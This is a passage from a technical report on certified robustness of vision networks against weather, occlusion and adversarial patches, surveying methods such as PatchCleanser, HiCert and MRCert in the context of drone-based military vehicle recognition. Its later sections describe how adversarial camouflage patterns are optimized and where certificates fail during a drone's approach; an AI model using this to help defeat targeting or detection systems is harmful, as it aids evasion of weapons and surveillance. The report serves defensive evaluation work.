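A formula isn't necessary if a developer has pictures of the same view in both conditions. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used the driving simulator CARLA to render each view in clear weather and again in fog, at night or with a low sun. They then defined

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_cond − x_clear),

where s runs from 0 to 1. Like uniform haze, this is a line segment with one input, and a proof covers every blend of the two pictures.

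Their networks steer a car instead of labeling objects. The proof bounds how far the steering can drift, and they compared this bound with the largest error that would keep the car in its lane, with 0.67 meters of room on each side. One calculation covered 133 camera positions on a simulated city road and took minutes on one graphics processor. They report a network that stayed within the allowed error in the conditions they had rendered but had its worst case at an intermediate strength. Testing only the lowest and highest strengths would have missed that case, although testing many strengths might have found it too.

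Ghalan and colleagues first tried a haze formula that accounted for about 85% of the variation in the simulator's foggy pictures in the area around the road. They dropped it because the steering network reacted much more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. A formula that produces convincing pictures may therefore still lead to wrong conclusions about a network's behavior.

Blending is more accurate for some conditions than for others. For the vehicle and the ridge, the halfway blend gives a t of 0.90 at one kilometer and 0.76 at three. This is close to real haze, where a t of 0.90 at one kilometer would mean 0.73 at three. Blending is much less accurate for a setting sun. A real shadow moves and lengthens as the sun goes down, but the blend only darkens the final shadow in its final place. A proof over the blends therefore doesn't cover the actual sequence of evening shadows.

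They also considered real photographs from the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which matches pictures taken in bad weather with clear pictures of the same place. But the two pictures come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and the scene also differ. They could not include rain even in the simulator, because it draws rain partly at random and no single rainy picture could serve as the end of the segment.

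### Certificates from a generative model

Snow can appear in many different patterns in the same scene. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) use a neural network to represent the set of pictures that such variation produces.

The developer starts by collecting pairs of pictures, each showing the same scene with and without the change. These pairs train a generator G, which takes the clear picture x and a short list of numbers called a latent code. The code controls how the change looks, such as its strength and pattern. Training also produces an average code μ(x) and a typical spread σ(x) for each picture. The perturbation set is then

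S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

The developer then connects the generator's output to the classifier's input and fixes x, which leaves z as the only input of the combined network. The verifier tries to prove that the label is correct for every z in the ball of radius δ. This is an ordinary norm-ball problem, except that the ball is in latent space instead of pixel space.

The last layer of most image generators contains sigmoids, S-shaped functions that many verifiers handle poorly. Wu and colleagues first enclose each sigmoid between straight lines and look for a counterexample. If they find one that exists only because the lines are too loose, they add a bent line that excludes it and try again. For one pair of networks with fog on CIFAR-10, this refinement raised the average certified δ from 0.273 to 0.287.

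They then tested ordinary classifiers on the first 100 correctly labeled images for each change, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The table shows how many images they certified.

| Images and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
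| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |

Fog was by far the hardest of the CIFAR-10 changes, and its average running time rose from 34 seconds at the smallest δ to 256 seconds at the largest. A formula would have been enough for the three easier changes, but not for fog.

A radius of 0.5 covers only a minority of the pictures the generator produces. Because δ counts standard deviations around the average code, about 38% of the pictures would fall within that radius if the generator had a single latent number, and far below 1% if it had ten. The set is centered on the average change, not on the clear photograph, so a certificate for fog at δ = 0.1 covers pictures close to the generator's average fog but does not necessarily cover clear air or the thickest fog.

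Wu and colleagues also compared training methods on sheared digits, which lean sideways. An ordinary classifier was right on 71.6% of the generator's pictures, and they certified 62.4% of the images they checked at δ = 0.1. Training against small pixel changes raised these figures to 79.5% and 73.8%, so norm-ball training helped modestly with another kind of change. Training on the generator's own pictures did best, with 96.5% and 86.6%. However, both training and the proof then use the same generator, so an error in it would affect both, and the certificate would not reveal it.

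Despite their paper's title, Wu and colleagues made their altered images with code for synthetic corruptions. Snow on a street sign appears only as an illustration. The annual verification competition has a benchmark called "real-world distribution shifts" that is based on this work. It consists of sheared handwritten digits, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Ladner and colleagues still list it among the tasks for 2026.

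### Whether the generated snow matches real snow

The main objection to this method is that the proof covers only the generator's snow, which may differ from the snow a camera will record. Wu and colleagues accept this limitation, but answer that a failed proof produces a counterexample, which a person can inspect to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This helps only when the proof fails. If the generator never puts snow on a vehicle's roof, the proof may succeed, and there will be no counterexample from which a person could notice the omission.

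A developer can measure how closely the generated pictures match real ones by using pairs held back from training. For each real snowy photograph, a program searches the latent ball for the code that generates the closest picture and records the distance between the two. Wu and colleagues cite a proof by Wong and Kolter that, under favorable training conditions, most real pairs have a code that generates a picture within a small distance of the real one.

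If all of 300 held-out photographs lie within a distance β of a generated picture, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of further photographs from the same source lie farther away. This is useful to know about the generator, but it doesn't put the real photographs inside the certified set. To include them, the verifier would have to prove stability for every picture within β of every generated one. An error of 0.02 per value would be hard to see, but in a 224 by 224 color photograph it adds up to an L2 distance of 7.8, compared with the radius of only 1.16 reached in the earlier smoothing example.

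Pixel distance can also miss differences that affect the network's output, as the fog formula did in the steering study. A developer should run the classifier on both the real photograph and its closest generated match and compare the scores. Agreement would support using the generator, but only for that classifier and the sampled conditions. For example, photographs of dry snow in one valley provide little evidence about wet snow in a city, and none about a vehicle whose crew has covered it with white netting.

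Paired photographs of military vehicles in different weather would be expensive to collect. A fixed camera over a test range could photograph parked vehicles through a winter, which would avoid the change of viewpoint between separate drives. But a cold, parked truck collects snow differently from one with a warm engine, and the leaves, the ground and the height of the sun also change between the two photographs.

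### From synthetic to real weather

Wu and colleagues seek certificates beyond the norm ball because several studies they cite found that changes in weather made networks less accurate. The certificates in this section rely on formulas, synthetic corruptions or a simulator. None was computed for photographs of real weather, and none is for a detector that finds vehicles from the air.

Real weather combines several changes. Rain darkens the road, creates reflections, leaves drops on the lens and usually comes with less light. Separate certificates for each change would not cover the combination. Haze also weakens contrasts that are already faint, as in the emblem example, so a detector may miss a small, distant vehicle before it can be classified.

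To find out how much of the problem a haze certificate covers, a developer can run the same detector on three sets of pictures: clear photographs, the same photographs with haze added by formula, and real hazy photographs with a similar t. The developer needs to count missed vehicles and false alarms separately. If the detector missed 5% of vehicles in clear air, 10% in the formula's haze and 30% in real haze, most of the loss would come from effects that the formula leaves out. A proof over the formula's haze would then be a poor guide to performance in the field, however wide a range of that haze it covered.

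### Thermal and radar images

A thermal camera records infrared radiation that objects emit, so its pictures depend on temperature more than on sunlight. A truck may be warmer than the road in the afternoon and colder at dawn. Between those times, its contrast with the road nearly disappears and then reverses. The haze formula can't represent this reversal because t is never negative, so haze only weakens contrast.

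A different formula could cover part of the effect. If a developer marks the engine cover, the wheels and the ground as separate regions, a temperature change adds roughly the same amount to every pixel in a region:

I′ = I + a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + a₃M₃.

Each M is 1 inside its region and 0 elsewhere, and each a is the change in that region. The formula is linear in these three changes, so a verifier could take them as inputs. The formula omits gradual differences within a region, such as heat that spreads from an exhaust. Many thermal cameras rescale the whole image when something very hot enters the view. If the rescaling is linear, the brightness and contrast formula already covers it. Thin haze usually affects thermal cameras less than ordinary ones, but fog droplets are about as large as the infrared wavelength and can block much of the signal.

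Radar needs a different weather model. The MSTAR radar used a wavelength of about three centimeters, thousands of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog has almost no effect on it. Weather mainly affects the image by changing the ground and vegetation. Wet soil reflects differently from dry soil, wet snow absorbs part of the beam, and wind moves branches while the radar is forming the image. These changes could affect a network's classification even if the vehicle's own radar reflection stays the same, because networks can learn to identify MSTAR vehicles from the surrounding ground.

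Radar images also contain speckle, a grainy pattern that forms when echoes from many small surfaces add up or cancel. Speckle multiplies a pixel's strength instead of adding to it. In an unaveraged image of uniform ground, about one pixel in 20 is more than three times as strong as the average, and about one in ten is less than a tenth as strong. An L∞ ball allows the same absolute change in bright and dark pixels, so it fits speckle badly. Taking the logarithm of each pixel turns multiplication into addition, so an L∞ ball on the logarithms allows every pixel to change by the same proportion. Existing verifiers could handle this ball without modification if the network took logarithms as its input. The certificates described above are all for ordinary images, so the thermal formula and the logarithmic ball are untested proposals here.

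## Certificates against patches and occlusion

A patch certificate covers every change inside one region of an image, wherever that region lies, up to a stated size. It fits a sticker or a printed panel on a vehicle far better than a norm ball does. Unlike a certificate for rotation or haze, it needs no formula for the new pixel values. The most accurate methods hide parts of the image from the network and check whether the predicted label stays the same, which works for large networks and ordinary photographs. Their main weakness is that a developer has to choose the maximum region size in advance, but a pattern on a real truck takes up more of the image as a drone approaches.

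### The patch model

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write the perturbation set as

A(x) = {r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′},

where r is a grid of ones containing a block of zeros, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and x′ can be any image at all. Outside the block the picture stays exactly as it was, and inside it the attacker chooses every pixel. In a 224 by 224 photograph, a block of 32 by 32 pixels takes up 2% of the area and has 193 × 193, or 37,249, possible positions.

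A patch at any one position can set 3,072 color values anywhere from black to white and leaves the other 147,456 unchanged. The closest norm ball is the L0 ball, and *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) calls the patch model a special case of it. An L0 ball of radius 1,024 pixels contains every such patch, but also every way of scattering 1,024 changed pixels across the photograph. A proof that covers only patches is much easier because it can ignore the scattered changes.

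The same certificate covers a solid object that hides part of the target, because "any content" includes a picture of a crate or a tree trunk. The object has to fit inside the block, though. A pole 5 pixels wide and 100 tall has half the area of the block but is three times as tall. Xiang and colleagues extend the certificate to such shapes by using six mask shapes, from 5 by 224 pixels to 224 by 5, which together can cover any upright rectangle of up to 1% of the image. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for square patches to 49.8% for these rectangles.

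Leaves and netting differ from a single patch because they spread over the whole vehicle. Suppose the cords of a net hide 10% of a truck that measures 160 by 50 pixels. They cover only 800 pixels, fewer than the 1,024 in a 32-by-32 patch, but the smallest square that contains them all is 160 pixels wide and takes up 51% of the photograph. A certificate for a 32-by-32 patch therefore does not apply to this net.

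The model also assumes that every pixel outside the block stays the same, but a real object may change some of them. A crate casts a shadow, and a bright panel can make a camera shorten its exposure and darken the whole picture. Image compression works on small blocks of pixels, so it can spread the effect of a patch several pixels beyond its edge. A developer can allow for the shadow and the compression by certifying a larger region, but a change in exposure affects the entire image and needs a different certificate.

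### Limiting the votes a patch can touch

The first certified defense against patches used interval bounds, as in the small network example earlier. According to Xiang and colleagues, its training takes so much computation that it is practical only for small networks and small images. Later methods rely on a patch being confined to one part of the image.

De-randomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, classifies many small pieces of the image separately and returns the label with the most votes. Suppose the pieces are vertical strips 19 pixels wide, with one strip starting at each of the 224 columns and wrapping around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. In the worst case, the patch switches all 50 votes from the right label to its closest rival, which shrinks the gap between them by 100 votes. If "truck" leads "bus" by 150 votes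 to 40, it still wins. If it leads by 130 to 60, the lead is too small to guarantee the label. The developer counts the strips instead of estimating a probability from random noise, so the guarantee has no confidence level.

PatchGuard, from 2021, applies a similar idea inside a single network. Each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. Those few could still take extreme values and dominate the final score, so PatchGuard combines features in a way that limits the influence of any small group.

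Both methods lose accuracy because no part of the network processes the whole object. A narrow strip of a truck may show only a wheel, which could also belong to a bus or an armored personnel carrier. For a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, Xiang and colleagues report 44.4% clean and 14.0% certified accuracy for de-randomized smoothing, and 54.6% and 26.0% for the better of two PatchGuard versions. Ordinary networks in the same study labeled 80% to 85% of the photographs correctly. Voting methods built on vision transformers have since narrowed the gap, and *MRCert* lists one with 70.8% clean and 41.4% certified accuracy for a 32-pixel patch.

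### Covering the patch with masks

PatchCleanser covers the patch instead of outvoting it. It masks one square of the image at a time and runs an ordinary network on the rest. The patch's location is unknown, so the developer needs a set of masks such that every possible patch lies completely under at least one of them.

For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks along each axis, Xiang and colleagues set the step s between masks and the mask width m as follows:

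s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉

m = p + s − 1

The brackets mean rounding up. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the step is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and the mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to end at the edge of the image. The first mask hides columns 0 to 63, so it covers any patch starting in columns 0 to 32. The second covers patches starting in columns 33 to 65, and so on up to column 192, the last place where a 32-pixel patch fits. Using the same positions vertically gives 36 masks, each with four times the area of the patch.

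The formula leaves no margin for a larger patch. A patch 33 pixels wide that starts at column 32 ends at column 64. The first mask misses column 64 and the second misses column 32, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Some masked copies of an attacked image still show the patch, and at least one doesn't. PatchCleanser uses a second round of masks to find a copy without it:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
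2. Otherwise, note the most common label. For each mask that gave a different label, add every mask in turn as a second mask. If all the resulting copies get the same label as the copy with the first mask alone, return that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

To certify a test image, the developer classifies the clean version under each of the 36 masks and each of the 630 pairs of masks, which makes 666 copies. If the network labels every copy correctly, the procedure returns the right label for every possible patch.

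The proof relies on a mask M that covers the whole patch. The attacked and clean images differ only under M, so applying M makes them identical. Any copy of the attacked image that includes M, with or without another mask, is therefore one of the 666 copies that the network labeled correctly.

The procedure cannot return a wrong label at step 1, because all 36 labels would have to be wrong and the copy under M has the right one.

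Step 2 cannot return a wrong label. That would require some first mask D to give the wrong label and every second mask to leave it unchanged. But M is one of the second masks, and the copy masked with both D and M gets the right label.

Suppose the procedure returned a wrong label at step 3. The most common label would then be wrong, so M, which gave the right label, would have been among the masks tested at step 2. Every second mask added to M also gives the right label, so M would have passed the test and the procedure would have stopped at step 2 with the right answer.

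The procedure has no other way left to return a label, so the label is correct. The proof does not depend on what the patch looks like, and it holds even against an attacker who knows the network and the masks. As with smoothing, the guarantee applies to the whole procedure, not to the network alone.

Xiang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet with a vision transformer, compared with 84.8% for the same network undefended. Certified accuracy was 62.1% for a patch covering 2% of the image. The average image took 0.67 seconds on one graphics processor. Using fewer masks cut this to 0.08 seconds, but the masks then had to be larger and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

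### When a mask hides the evidence

PatchCleanser works only if the network can recognize an object with two large squares missing. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that networks often can't do this with traffic signs, whose meaning depends on a small symbol in the middle. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified between 1.7% and 4.8% of 2,000 test images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. In one of the two networks they tested, a single mask over the center raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%, and PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

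Training the networks on signs covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks raised certified accuracy to 53.5% for a small network and 60.0% for a larger one. Under a digital attack designed for the undefended networks, PatchCleanser with ordinary training gave slightly worse results than no defense (74.6% correct compared with 76.6% for the larger network). After the new training, the defended network classified 85.7% of the attacked signs correctly.

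Training with masks encourages the network to rely on whatever remains visible around the edges, which may be the shape of a traffic sign's border or the ground around a vehicle in a radar image. Shaya's experiments showed that the ground is enough to identify many MSTAR vehicles. A developer could therefore raise certified accuracy by teaching the network to recognize the test range, so anyone who trains with masks should also test the network on vehicles in new places.

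No training can solve the problem when a patch can cover all the evidence that distinguishes two classes. In the earlier example, an ambulance differs from an army truck only by an emblem of 10 by 10 pixels. An attacker who covers the emblem with plain paint makes the photograph of the ambulance identical to that of the truck. No defense can both certify the ambulance and recognize the truck, because it would have to label the same image "ambulance" for the first and "truck" for the second.

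### A single round of masks

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims better results with one round of masking. It arranges the masks so that exactly six of them cover each possible patch position. If all the masked copies of an image get the same label, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree and some label appears exactly six times, it returns that one, on the reasoning that those six must be the copies without the patch. Otherwise it returns the majority label. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, the paper reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy, the latter 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's.

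The certified figure of 75.5% calls for caution because the paper's theorems prove that enough masks cover every patch, but not that the voting rule then returns the right label. Suppose the six patch-free copies are all correctly classified as "truck", and so is a seventh, in which a mask covers all but a few pixels of the patch. "Truck" then has seven votes instead of six, so the special rule doesn't apply and a wrong majority wins. This could happen without the attacker planning it, since a few pixels of a patch often have no effect. Until someone proves that the rule works, or adds a condition that excludes such cases, the figure is not comparable with PatchCleanser's certified accuracy.

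The claimed saving in computation also depends on the settings. Lyu and colleagues point out that their number of network runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with its square. But their masks for a 2% patch are only 48 pixels wide, so by their own formula they need 42 × 28 = 1,176 of them, more than the 666 copies PatchCleanser needs to try every pair of masks.

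### Raising an alarm instead of recovering the label

The methods so far offer certified recovery, which guarantees that the system returns the right label despite the patch. Certified detection guarantees only that the system raises an alarm if a patch makes the network's label wrong.

One mask at a time is enough to detect a harmful patch. The system raises an alarm if any masked copy gets a different label from the full image. If the network labels every masked copy of the clean image correctly, any patch that makes it mislabel the full image will set off the alarm, because the copy with the patch covered still gets the right label.

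Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extend this rule to images on which some masked copies get wrong labels. Their method, HiCert, certifies an image if the network's confidence, a score between 0 and 1, is below a threshold such as 0.8 for every wrongly labeled masked copy. In use, it raises an alarm if any masked copy gets a different label from the full image or has a confidence below the threshold.

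The proof again uses the copy with the patch covered, which the attacker cannot influence. The alarm sounds if that copy has the right label, because it then disagrees with the attacked image, and also if it has a wrong label, because its confidence is then below the threshold.

The table shows results on ImageNet for a 32-pixel patch and a network with a clean accuracy of 82.5%.

| Rule | Certified accuracy | False alarms on correctly labeled clean images |
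|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies nearly every image that the network labels correctly, but it raises an alarm on almost half of them when there is no patch. A system that raised an alarm on every image would certify all of them, so certified detection accuracy means little without the false alarm rate.

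Earlier results also suggest that detection has less of an advantage than it first appears. Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with Minority Reports, an older detection method, using the same masks and a 2% patch. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images, but when they adjusted it to keep clean accuracy at about 84%, it certified roughly 60%, about the same as PatchCleanser.

For a weapon, the value of an alarm depends on what the patch is meant to do. If someone puts a pattern on a bus so that a drone will take it for a military truck, an alarm that stops the attack is a good outcome. But a tank crew hiding from the weapon may also be content with a system that gives no answer. An alarm also doesn't solve the problem of an ambulance whose emblem has been painted over, because to catch every such ambulance, the system would have to raise an alarm on every ordinary army truck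 of the same model.

### An image that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate starts from a clean, labeled test image, but an operator would prefer to certify the image that has just arrived, which may already contain a patch. One simple approach, which doesn't require the correct label, is to check whether all the masked copies get the same label as the full image. This check can't certify an image whose label the patch has changed, because the copy with the patch covered gets a different label from the full image.

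*MRCert* gets around this by certifying that one more patch, anywhere on the received image, would not change the answer. If the received image already contains a patch, replacing it with the original pixels gives back the clean image. That replacement changes only one region, so the certificate covers it, and the received image must get the same answer as the clean one. The norm-ball check on arriving images relied on the same reasoning.

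The proof has to allow for two patches, the one already present and the hypothetical second one. MRCert looks for a first mask after which up to three more masks, in any combination, leave the label unchanged. On ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch, its clean accuracy is 81.3% and it certifies 39.5% of clean images. A developer can show in advance for only 15.6% of clean images that every patched version would also receive a certificate. This share rises to 38.7% with a patch half as wide.

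In a test with real digital attacks on 500 ImageNet photographs, *MRCert* returned a correct, certified label for 24.8% of the images. *PatchCURE* (2023), which builds on PatchCleanser's double masking, could certify none of them. PatchCURE returned the correct label more often, for 62.2% of the images compared with MRCert's 49.0%, but an operator could not have told which of its labels to trust. MRCert's certificate guarantees only that the label is the one the clean image would have received, which may be wrong.

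The table below compares the methods on ImageNet for a patch covering about 2% of the image. The figures for the first three methods come from Xiang and colleagues. The times were measured on different graphics processors, and MRCert's time is an average per image, based on certifying 50,000 images in 34 hours.

| Method | Guarantee | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
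| De-randomized smoothing | Right label | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4.7 s per image |
| PatchGuard | Right label | 54.6% | 26.0% | 0.04 s per image |
| PatchCleanser | Right label | 83.9% | 62.1% | 0.67 s per image |
| CertMask | Right label, proof incomplete | 84.5% | 75.5% | 1,176 masked copies |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | Alarm | 82.5% | 82.0% | False alarms on 48.6% of correct images |
| MRCert | Right label, usable on arriving images | 81.3% | 39.5% | 2.4 s per image |

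### Several objects in one image

All of these methods give an image a single label. PatchDEMUX handles images with several objects by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no decision, such as whether the image contains a truck, and applying PatchCleanser to each decision. If the decision about trucks is certified, no single patch of the stated size can make the system miss a truck that is there or report one that isn't.

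Jacob and colleagues score an image by assuming that every uncertified answer is wrong. Suppose a photograph contains a truck, a person and a bus, and the system certifies the first two but fails to certify "no" for two absent classes. The certified recall, or guaranteed share of present classes that are found, is 2/3. The certified precision, or guaranteed share of reported classes that are present, is 2/4. These figures can be too pessimistic, because a patch that hides the bus may have to be in a different place from one that adds a false class. Jacob and colleagues therefore offer a tighter calculation for an attacker with only one patch.

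On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, PatchDEMUX had an average precision (precision summarized over different levels of recall) of 85.3% on clean images and a guaranteed 44.9% under attack. An undefended network scored 91.1% on clean images. On PASCAL VOC, a similar collection, PatchDEMUX scored 92.6% on clean images and a guaranteed 56.0% under attack.

The certificate doesn't cover the location or number of objects. If a photograph shows three trucks and a patch hides two of them, the answer "yes, there is a truck" is still correct, but a weapon that has to aim at one vehicle needs a bounding box around that vehicle.

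DetectorGuard, which Xiang and Mittal published in 2021, works with object detectors. It runs a patch-resistant classifier over small windows of the image to find places that seem to contain an object, and raises an alarm if the detector has drawn no box there. If an object is certified, a patch cannot hide it from the detector without triggering the alarm.

ObjectSeeker (2023) provides a form of certified recovery. For each of many vertical and horizontal lines across the image, it blanks out one side and runs the detector on the other. Some of these partial images leave out the patch, and the system merges their boxes with those from the full image. For a certified object, the output will include at least one box that overlaps it under any patch of the stated size and position. The developer can build the defense without knowing the patch size, but the proof for each object still depends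 on a specified size.

Both methods guard against patches that hide an object, but neither limits how many false boxes a patch can create. A certificate of this kind could hold for every truck in the picture while a patch made the detector draw a box around an empty stretch of road. Missed targets and false targets are the two errors that matter most in a weapon, and these certificates address only the first. They also guarantee only that a box overlaps an object, not that it fits the object.

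### An approaching drone

Patch sizes in these studies are shares of the image, but a painted pattern has a fixed size in meters. When the camera's distance to the pattern halves, the pattern appears twice as wide and tall, so it fills four times as much of the image.

Suppose a truck seen from the side fills 5% of the frame at 400 meters, and a square pattern covers 10% of the truck. The table gives the sizes in a 224 by 224 pixel image.

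| Distance | Truck's share of the image | Pattern's share of the image | Width of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 5% | 0.5% | 16 pixels |
| 200 m | 20% | 2% | 32 pixels |
| 100 m | Too large for the frame | 8% | 63 pixels |

A certificate for a 32-pixel patch holds only until the drone is about 200 meters away. At 20 meters per second, the certificate doesn't cover the last ten seconds of the approach, when an error matters most. If the crew paints the same area as a stripe four times as long as it is wide, the stripe reaches 32 pixels in length at about 400 meters, so the certificate stops holding at twice the distance.

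The certificate also has a problem at long range. At 400 meters, a truck 3.2 times as long as it is high measures about 90 by 28 pixels. The masks for a 32-pixel patch are 64 pixels wide, so two of them can hide all of the truck except a sliver at most two pixels wide. The network would have to output "truck" with almost no truck in view, which it could do only by recognizing the background. Even at 200 meters, where the truck measures 179 by 56 pixels, two masks can hide about 70% of it. A 2% certificate for the whole frame is therefore hard to obtain at long range without relying on the background, and it no longer applies at short range.

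A developer could assume a larger patch from the start. Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of ImageNet photographs for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 by 112, a quarter of the image. In the example, a 64-pixel certificate would hold down to about 100 meters, but it would need masks 90 pixels wide, which would hide even more of a distant truck.

Many systems first find the vehicle and then enlarge it to fill the classifier's input. If the crop fits tightly around the truck, the pattern takes up about 10% of it at every distance, so the developer needs to certify only one size, though it is much larger than 2%. A square pattern covering 10% of the crop is 71 pixels wide, and PatchCleanser's formula then gives masks 96 pixels wide. Two of these masks hide up to 37% of the crop. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at this size would lie between the 46.1% and 20.5% above.

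Cropping lets a developer state the limit as a share of the vehicle, for example "any one pattern up to 10% of the visible truck". The limit still depends on the viewpoint. A pattern of 2.4 square meters covers 10% of the long side of the truck in the earlier example, but about a third of its front if the front measures 2.5 by 3 meters. As with the radar pre-screener described earlier, the certificate doesn't cover a truck that the first program misses or crops badly because of the pattern.

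### More than one patch, and other changes at once

The standard threat model does not cover an attacker with two patches. PatchCleanser can be extended to this case by treating every pair of masks as a single mask, but certification then requires checking all combinations of up to four masks. With 36 masks, this means 66,711 masked copies of each image instead of 666. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs, two small patches were harder to defend against than one large patch with the same total area. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of the photographs against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. *MRCert* reports that neither of the two rival methods tested could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

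No patch certificate can cover paint over the whole vehicle. A region as large as the truck could contain a perfect picture of a bus or the empty road, so no method can guarantee the answer "truck" for all possible contents. A certificate for adversarial camouflage would need a narrower set of allowed patterns, such as a limited range of colors, and a way to calculate how the paint looks from each direction.

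Combining a patch with haze also violates the threat model, because haze changes the pixels outside the patch. A developer might combine the two kinds of proof. If a verifier showed that each of the 666 masked copies keeps the right label at every haze level from t = 1 to t = 0.8, PatchCleanser would return the right label for any patch at any haze level in that range. Each proof would have only one input, the haze level, as in the haze example, but the verifier would have to handle a network large enough to recognize masked objects. The same approach could work for rotation if the masks were large enough to cover the turned patch. A 32-pixel square turned by 10 degrees needs an upright square of 38 pixels to contain it. Both combinations are this report's proposals and are untested.

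Certified recovery provides no useful guarantee for images that the network already gets wrong. With PatchCleanser, these are 16% of clean ImageNet photographs, and an attacker can leave the error in place. HiCert does better. At a threshold of 0.8, it raised an alarm on about 94% of the clean images that its network mislabeled. The remaining 6% received the same wrong label under every mask, each time with high confidence. A vehicle of a type missing from the training data could produce the same pattern, and the system would then raise no alarm, whether or not the vehicle had a patch on it.

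## Printed patches and adversarial paint in physical tests

A printed or painted pattern can make a network miss a real vehicle, but the success rate varies between physical tests. Researchers have tried such patterns on full-size cars, scale models and an umbrella. The effect is sometimes large, but in one test on a real car it was less than half as large as in simulation. A patch certificate could cover the simplest of these attacks, a single patch on a roof, but no certificate described so far covers patterns over a whole vehicle.

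### How a pattern survives printing and distance

Researchers find these patterns by computer search. A program places a trial pattern in many pictures of the target, runs a detector on them and adjusts the pattern to lower the detector's scores. A pattern tuned to one picture would usually fail in others, so the program also varies the pattern's size, angle and brightness and keeps the adjustments that lower the scores on average. For a pattern that covers a whole vehicle, the program renders a three-dimensional model of the vehicle from many sides.

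Printing and distance limit which patch designs can work. A printer can't reproduce every color on a screen, so the search for a design favors printable colors. It also favors broad shapes over fine detail, because a camera averages everything that falls within one pixel. If each pixel covers 12.5 centimeters, a 1.2 by 0.84 meter panel on a car's roof appears as about ten by seven pixels.

The finished pattern works in many views but not all, which may be enough for an attacker. Designers usually have a copy of the detector they want to fool. An army would rarely have its enemy's detector, so it matters whether a pattern works on detectors that weren't used to design it.

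### Patches on and around cars

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), den Hollander, Adhikari and colleagues used patches to hide aircraft from aerial image detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues printed patches for three real cars and filmed them from above in a side street and a car park. They recorded the YOLOv3 detector's objectness score, its estimate of how likely a box is to contain an object. In the street, a patch on the roof cut the average score to between 20% and 34% of its level without a patch. In the car park, the scores of the three cars fell to 21%, 51% and 75%.

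Du and colleagues did not print random patterns for comparison, so some of this loss may come from having any large sheet of paper on the roof. In their digital images, random patterns cut the score by an average of 29% in the street and 51% in the car park. Two of the three printed patches in the car park cut it by no more than that 51%.

They also laid printed strips on the ground around the cars. In digital images of the street, the strips cut the score by 81% and the roof patch cut it by 71%. The printed roof patch worked better than the printed strips on two cars parked in the sun. It cut their scores by 75% and 71%, while the strips cut them by 57% and 25%.

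Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report the same reversal. Their best digital layout, strips around the car, cut the score by 85.51%, compared with 72.59% for the roof patch. They suggest that strips work only in an exact position relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. However, their eleven printed results are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom they cite in their table. The 2026 study therefore seems to add no new physical evidence, and the evidence for the advantage of roof patches still comes from three cars filmed no later than 2021.

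In the newer study's digital tests, how the patches ranked also depended on the measure. Woo and Lee designed some patches with simulated snow, rain and fog and concluded that this did not help. These patches were weaker by objectness score in all six comparisons, but stronger in all six by mean average precision, which scores the detector's final boxes.

Without patches, the detector's mean average precision was 56%. Simulated weather alone reduced it to 34%, and random patterns reduced it to 20–40% in clear conditions. The designed patches reduced it to 4–11%. By this measure, a large part of the drop came from covering the car or changing its surroundings, not from the pattern's design.

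In *FlyTrap*, a paper from the 2026 NDSS security conference, an umbrella printed with an adversarial pattern drew tracking drones toward a person. A drone can follow someone at a fixed distance by keeping them the same size in the picture. If a pattern shrinks the box that the tracker draws around the person, the drone flies closer. This kind of test includes the drone's own movement, unlike the studies of filmed cars.

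### Patterns that cover a whole vehicle

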